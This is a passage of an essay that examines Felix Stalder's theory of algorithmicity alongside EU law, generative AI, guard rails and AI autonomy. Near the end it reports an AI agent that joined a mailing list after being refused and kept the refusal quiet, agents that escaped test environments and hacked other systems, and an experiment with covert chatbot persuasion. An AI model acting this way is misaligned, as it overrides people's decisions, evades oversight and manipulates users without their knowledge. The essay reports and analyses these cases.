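Stalder's charge of neoliberalism fits welfare offices even less well. The campaign group Liberties lists the Dutch benefits scandal among the controversies over automated decisions. In that case the tax authority, with help from a risk-scoring model, wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents over childcare payments. The state wanted to catch cheats, and competition had little to do with it. Transplant services rank patients for scarce kidneys by published rules on factors such as waiting time and tissue match, and few people would call that neoliberal. The charge describes commercial systems much better than public ones, but Stalder's A-to-B argument holds for both, because somebody chose what each system was for.

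### Deciding together

Stalder would start with a different purpose and then look for the technology to serve it. In his main example, air pollution, a city could combine weather reports, traffic data and body data from people's fitness trackers to regulate traffic before fine dust reached harmful levels. He complains that authorities now wait until the air has been bad for some time, then react so slowly that the weather has already cleared it. He insists on public consultations or referendums about such a system, because it could otherwise enable authoritarianism and paternalism.

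The idea is appealing, but it would need health data from a great many people, so it still raises the problem of surveillance. Stalder also admits that, outside the fight against epidemics, he knows of no algorithmic model that both makes people aware of being a collective and lets them act as one. Even the smart power grid was unproven, and one of his footnotes cites a study for the German economics ministry in which smart meters cost households more than they saved.

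In the book, Stalder presents the same choice as one between post-democracy and the commons. Under post-democracy, he says, more and more people have to act on their own responsibility but can't influence the conditions they act under. He calls this authoritarian at its core and sees it most clearly in Facebook and Google. A user's like, for instance, helps adjust the ranking, but the user has no say in what the ranking is for. Stalder thinks daily use of these services makes the arrangement feel normal, and that this contributes to its "otherwise inexplicable" acceptance elsewhere. "Inexplicable" seems too strong, since people put up with workplaces where a few made the decisions long before Facebook existed.

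The commons would reconnect participation with decision-making and bring together economic, social and ethical questions, which modern institutions mostly keep apart. It doesn't require one person, one vote. Eurozine's *Digital solidarity* explains that people who contribute more to a digital commons often have a greater say in it, because the main danger is that too few contribute. That suits a software project better than a search engine, since a restaurant owner whose page drops out of sight may have contributed nothing to the engine and still has a lot at stake.

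Facebook's votes on its general policies suggest that a ballot of all users is the wrong way for very large numbers of people to decide on ranking criteria. From 2009 the company let users vote on policy changes, but the result was binding only if 30 per cent of them took part. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted, out of roughly a billion, and nearly nine in ten of them opposed the company's proposals, one of which was to abolish the votes. Facebook went ahead anyway. The low turnout is poor evidence that people don't care, because the company had written the documents and set the threshold.

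People could instead settle a few general questions, such as whether a reply to a post should count for more than a like. Transplant rules show that this is possible where everyone agrees what the ranking is for, but there is no such agreement about web search. In scilog's *Zwischen digitaler Macht und demokratischer Zukunft* (2026), Astrid Mager, an Austrian sociologist of technology, finds it absurd that we use a single tool for shopping, academic texts and investigative research. She proposes a public index of the web on which many different search engines could build. The public would then have to agree only on the index, and each engine could have its own ranking. People would still see different lists, but they could know whose rules they had chosen.

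Stalder (2026) writes in *The Decline of the Digital Commons* that digital capitalism partly absorbed the commons during the 2010s, and that the political ambiguity of the idea of the commons made this easier. He adds that the commercial rollout of AI now threatens many of the everyday practices that survived.

### What European law offers now

In 2017 Stalder also made a more modest demand, that workers and consumers be able to find out whether an automated system had discriminated against them and claim damages if it had. Otherwise, he argued, the victims alone would bear the consequences.

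The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, goes some way towards this. It restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly serious effects. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary or the person explicitly consents, but the person can then contest the result and ask for a human to step in. People can also demand meaningful information about the logic involved, and sue for damages if a breach of the rules harms them. The EU's Court of Justice has read these rights broadly. In 2023 it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it, and in 2025 that a company can't simply cite trade secrets to refuse an explanation. An insurer in the EU that copied Admiral's plan today could try to rely on consent, which many young drivers would give for the reason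 Stalder describes.

These rights may soon become weaker. According to a European Trade Union Institute study reported in Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026), the European Commission's planned changes to the GDPR would reduce employees' data protection rights. Uber drivers, for example, have requested their data to defend their rights as workers. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the member states agreed their negotiating position on the changes in October 2026. They will next negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing rules still apply.

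The AI Act of 2024 goes further by giving people a right to a clear explanation of a high-risk AI system's role when an organisation uses it for a decision that seriously affects them. But according to iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*, the EU has postponed its rules for these systems, including those used for credit scoring, to 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation is in a separate chapter of the Act, and it is unclear how much anyone can do with it before then. It wouldn't help Admiral's customers anyway, because the list of high-risk systems covers pricing for life and health insurance but not for car insurance.

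The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires online platforms to state the main criteria of their recommender systems. The largest platforms and search engines must also offer at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Users can therefore choose between rankings that the company has designed, but they have no vote on the criteria.

Discrimination remains hard to detect because it is a pattern across many people, and each person can normally request only their own file. The Digital Services Act partly addresses this by letting approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study the risks those platforms create for society. Insurers and employers have no comparable duty to share data.

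## Does the concept still fit generative AI?

Search engines, feeds and insurers' risk models sort things or people that already exist. Generative AI produces new text, images or other output from patterns in its training data, so a concept built around sorting may not cover it.

Stalder thinks his three forms still apply, but are no longer equally important. In Stalder and Sudmann's *Generative Systems and the Politics of Knowledge*, an interview from January 2025 that Sudmann published in August 2026, he recalls that referentiality, communality and algorithmicity seemed to carry roughly equal weight when he wrote most of the book in 2015. He says the algorithmic form now clearly dominates and has absorbed much of what the other two described. Models now recombine existing material statistically, and Stalder thinks communities' negotiation over criteria also takes place within these systems.

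This is easy to accept about recombination, but it is harder to find the community in generative AI. Some group judgement enters chatbots during training, when companies have people compare pairs of answers and then adjust the model towards the answers they preferred. But most of these raters never meet, and they follow the company's instructions, so they resemble an aggregate in Stalder's sense more than a community. His own example of modelling a city's traffic is better, because the specialists still argue with one another about what goes into the model. Sociologists and physicists each have to recast what they know to fit it, and he thinks AI could become a common frame of reference in the same way.

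Stalder cites the lists of the world's largest companies and richest people as a sign that the algorithmic form is dominant. Those lists show who makes money from algorithmic systems, but they don't show whether the systems also dominate how people make meaning.

### From ten links to one answer

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on weights adjusted during training, mostly by having the model predict existing text. Many chatbots also run a web search before answering. Ranking software selects a few pages, and their text becomes part of the model's input. The pages are still ranked, but the user may never look at the ranked list.

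Suppose Mira, who watched the video about clay ovens, wants to know whether she can build one with soil from her garden. A search engine gives her ten links, in which a potter recommends garden soil, a forum user describes an oven that cracked, and a shop that sells clay advises against using soil. Mira can see that these people disagree and that one of them has something to sell. If she asks a chatbot instead, it answers that garden soil will do if it contains enough clay, and explains how to test a handful. This is probably good advice, and it saves her half an hour, but she no longer sees the disagreement or the shop's motive. The chatbot may list its sources, though Mira has less reason to open them.

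Google's search engine reduced 100 million links to ten, and the reader did the rest of the work. Generative AI does most of that work too, which is algorithmicity in Stalder's original sense, but to a greater degree. In the interview, he asks how we come to know something when the answer arrives as "an oracular pronouncement from a black box".

A generated picture fits less well. Someone who asks for a picture of a pope doesn't need help sorting through existing pictures, and the new one adds to the material that other software has to sort. It counts as algorithmic only in Stalder's looser sense, which covers anything that machines arrange in advance. The argument that we would be blind without algorithms therefore supports systems that search and summarise, but it doesn't show that a culture needs image generators.

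### Popes and guard rails

Stalder wants to drop the words "artificial" and "intelligence". He argues that nobody can say what intelligence is or whether a machine's version is comparable to ours, and that "artificial" obscures how much these systems depend on minerals, water and energy. He would rather ask what the systems generate, which includes content, claims to knowledge, dependence on commercial infrastructure, and ideology. His example of ideology is the industry's promise that a future, far more capable AI will repair the climate damage that today's AI adds to.

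This sensibly avoids a tiresome debate, but it can also lead people to neglect what the systems can do. Researchers don't need to define intelligence to test whether a model can finish a day's programming work unaided, and the answer affects how much power its owners have.

Stalder's main example is the pictures of popes that people made with Google's Gemini in early 2024. When users asked for a pope, Gemini produced people of different sexes and skin colours. The pictures went viral as a scandal about "wokeness", and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised. Stalder opens his German essay on generative AI by asking why an "Indian popess" caused such a stir.

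Stalder doesn't dispute that there has never been a female pope, and historians broadly agree on this. But the training data probably included pictures of one, such as a woodcut from a 1539 Bern edition of Boccaccio's book on famous women. In his view, the generated pictures were never records of the past, and a picture of an old white man with a beatific smile would have been no more accurate. He borrows the term "generic pastness" from the image researcher Roland Meyer for this endless variation on clichés about history. Nickl's *False Heroes and a Disappearing Soldier* reports that Meyer compares image generators to wish-fulfilment machines, and also mentions a US president who posted pictures of himself as a king and as a church leader.

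The company's own rules can greatly change what the generator produces. To take invented figures, suppose that 1 in 100 training pictures labelled "pope" shows a woman, and that the generator reproduces this share. The chance of getting at least one woman in four pictures is then 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4 per cent. If the company adds a rule that raises the share to 40 per cent, the chance becomes 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87 per cent. Google similarly explained that it had tried to correct for the under-representation of some groups.

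Developers call such rules guard rails. Stalder thinks the angry critics had a point, because nobody had authorised Google's managers and engineers to decide such things. He also thinks many of them simply wanted guard rails of their own, and he cites Elon Musk's "anti-woke" chatbot Grok. Removing the rules wouldn't make a system neutral. A program that learns from a firm's past hires how to sort job applications will keep excluding the kinds of people the firm used to exclude.

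Choosing different training data also changes what a model can produce. For *Babylonian Vision* (2020), the artist Nora Al-Badri trained a model on 10,000 images of Mesopotamian and related artefacts from five museums and used it to generate images of objects that never existed. Most of the large collections had not made their data available, and some of them required a separate form for every image, so she had to get images by other means.

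### Can generated output be correct?

Stalder generalizes from the example of the popes to a distinction between analytical and generative AI. Analytical AI makes statements about data, such as labeling a photograph "cat" or "dog", so people can check whether it is right. Generative AI uses much the same technique to make something new, which people judge as beautiful or ugly, good or bad. He concludes that only analytical AI can be more or less correct.

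A result in mathematics contradicts this. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A generative model therefore produced a new text that is correct whether or not anyone likes it.

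Stalder could reply that the two categories blend into each other, as he says himself. He puts translation nearer the analytical side because a translator can make plain mistakes, but when several versions are equally right, we pick the one we prefer. He could treat proofs the same way. A 76,000-line version of the proof appeared within days, and Michael Rubinstein's computer checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confirmed both versions. Anyone who prefers the shorter one is making an aesthetic judgement, or at least a practical one. Stalder could therefore keep the distinction as a matter of degree, but he would have to give up the word "cannot".

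He would have to give it up in other areas besides mathematics. People ask chatbots for dates, drug doses and the rules on parental leave, and the answers can be wrong. Even whether a picture is wrong depends on its use. A picture of John Paul II with a beard is harmless on a birthday card but a mistake in a school textbook. Stalder's worry about oracles also assumes that a generated answer could be false, since otherwise there would be little reason to ask how we know it.

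The proof also makes the worry about oracles more precise. Nobody has to trust Claude about the Riemann hypothesis, because anyone with enough computing power can run the checker. Mira would have to build the oven to test her answer, and she could have the same difficulty with a page that a person wrote.

### The black cloud

Stalder's argument is stronger when he discusses who owns the infrastructure. He sees generative AI as the latest stage in a long centralisation of networks. From the early 1980s, open standards let independent machines exchange data, so any mail server could reach any other, whoever owned it. After the dot-com crash of 2000, Facebook and other platforms concentrated the infrastructure in a few companies, but their users still wrote to one another. With large language models, from around 2020, Stalder thinks communication itself is becoming centralised, because people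 now address the model instead of each other and are told to try another prompt if the answer disappoints them.

This overstates the change, since people still write to each other. Anyone can also download some models and run them on their own hardware. Stalder allows for this, taking the Chinese model DeepSeek as a hint that developers could build powerful tools on a much smaller scale.

Stalder calls the combination of giant data centres and unreadable models the "black cloud". Its opacity is partly technical, because even when a model sets out its reasoning in steps, it remains unclear how those steps relate to the process that produced the answer. Companies add secrecy by spreading the work across the world so that outsiders can hardly trace it, building data centres as closed high-security sites, and using non-disclosure agreements that can stop even public bodies from revealing how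 much water a data centre receives. The point about corporate secrecy seems more useful politically, because a parliament can order a company to publish its water use but can't make a model's billions of weights readable.

According to Stalder, the resulting power works differently from surveillance capitalism, Shoshana Zuboff's term for a business built on recording people's behaviour to predict and steer it. The typical tool of surveillance capitalism was the consumer profile, which companies used to target advertisements. He suggests that the typical tool of the new order may be the AI filter for job applications. It changes applicants' life chances by determining who gets any further, and isn't meant to change their attitudes.

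By Stalder's own distinction, though, such a filter is analytical, because it judges existing people, much as Admiral's app would have done in 2016. Generative AI probably adds volume. Applicants can now write a tailored letter in a minute, so employers receive more letters and have more reason to let software reject most of them. This is again algorithmicity in the narrow sense, with machines both writing and sorting the letters. Stalder's remark that applicants have no recourse is too strong for Europe, where the law gives them some, though it is hard to use.

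### Ethics as a restraint

Stalder doubts that AI ethics will do much about this. He repeats a joke from his lawyer friends that ethics is for people who don't want to be punished when they are caught cheating. He argues that the companies driving AI move wealth upwards into very few hands, and that "sprinkling ethical dust on top" won't restrain them.

Stalder's evidence is how crawlers treat robots.txt, a small text file in which a website can ask them to stay away from some or all of its pages. No technical barrier enforces the request. The big search engines generally seemed to respect it, but he says the newer crawlers often ignore it, fetch the same material thousands of times and overwhelm the sites. He still values ethical debate in the long run, because people will eventually need shared ideas about these technologies.

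The example is a good one, but it also shows that a convention can work for a long time. Search engine companies had a reason to follow it, because they sent visitors to the sites they copied and needed the sites' goodwill. A system that composes its own answer sends fewer visitors, so both sides have less to gain from this arrangement. Conventions can also become firmer obligations. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commits the companies that sign it to follow robots.txt, and they can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. That clause would have been hard to write if website owners and engineers hadn't already agreed on how crawlers should behave.

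The pictures of the popes are also evidence against Stalder on this point. Google's guard rail was an ethical rule, and it changed the pictures a great deal. Stalder objected that Google alone had decided on the rule, which is different from saying that such rules have no effect.

### Tool, participant or partner?

If companies and governments can't blame the machine, somebody must be responsible for what it produces. Stalder (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Öffentlichkeit*, asks whether AI is taking over the public sphere, now that AI "slop" is everywhere, and answers no. He argues that AI is not autonomous and will not become so, but that people use it to shape public debate as they want. This continues his argument that somebody always chooses A and B. His account seems right for most AI images in politics. However, his claim that AI will not become autonomous is a forecast, and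 it doesn't follow from the fact that people set the goals today.

The sociologist Dirk Baecker gives machines a larger role and argues that they are taking part in communication for the first time. His book *Digitalisierung* (not the textbook of the same title mentioned earlier) describes computers as having their own "alien" intelligence. A taz review of the book, titled *KI, Digitalisierung und Gesellschaft* (2026), summarizes his position as the view that AIs are social actors. In *Der Durkheim-Test*, Baecker (2026) replaces Turing's question of whether people could mistake a machine's answers for a human's with the question of whether the machine can fit into a social community. He names the test after the sociologist Émile Durkheim and takes the idea from Susan Leigh Star, who studied how groups solve problems together. He also recalls a guess by his teacher Niklas Luhmann that consciousness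 might turn out to be easier to build than social behaviour.

Baecker and Stalder contradict each other less directly than it seems, because a participant in a conversation can still speak for somebody else, as a press officer does.

Kettemann's *Klopft ein KI-Agent an die Tür* describes a case that is harder to classify. An AI agent called Velvet Vale asked to join AIR-L, a mailing list for about 7,500 internet researchers. The association behind the list refused in early September. The agent subscribed anyway through the automatic sign-up, read the list for weeks and then introduced itself politely, without mentioning the refusal. The association removed it within hours, and more than 100 replies followed in two days. Kettemann insists that people deploy machines for their own purposes, and here a private individual had supplied the technical set-up and presumably a loose instruction to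 follow academic debates. But Kettemann also calls the agent autonomous enough to get around a refusal.

Velvet Vale seems to fail the Durkheim test, because it got past the software but not the members. The result for Stalder's claim is mixed. Somebody chose B, but so vaguely that the system determined how to reach it, including whether to respect a refusal. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters noted in December 2026 in an article about a Bloomberg report. One can still say that these agents are not autonomous, because people built them and gave them their tasks. But "not autonomous" then means only that the goals came from people, which offers little reassurance about what the agents will do.

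Kettemann also notes that bots had long been able to collect the list's public archive without any member protesting. People seem to tolerate a machine that copies and sorts in the background much more readily than one that joins the conversation.

Some evidence suggests that chatbots have more influence when they argue openly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report an experiment with 3,160 people. Over eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, which moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single, openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. The researchers set the chatbot's task in both cases, which fits Stalder's view that people use these systems for their own ends. But the concept of algorithmicity draws attention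 to influence that people don't notice, which had very little effect here. The comparison isn't quite even, because the covert chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, and we can't infer much from one policy about slop that reaches millions. Still, the open conversation looks more like persuasion by argument than like sorting.

Elena Esposito, another sociologist who builds on Luhmann, treats algorithms as partners in communication rather than as intelligences. A partner needn't understand anything, as long as the other person finds the exchange informative. In her account, algorithms do this by using what people have already put online, as PageRank did with links. She and Stalder both set intelligence aside and see the machine as relying on other people's material. Esposito's approach better explains why a chatbot's argument can persuade someone who knows that no person is behind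 it, while Stalder's better explains the role of the company that runs the chatbot, which can change how it answers everyone overnight.
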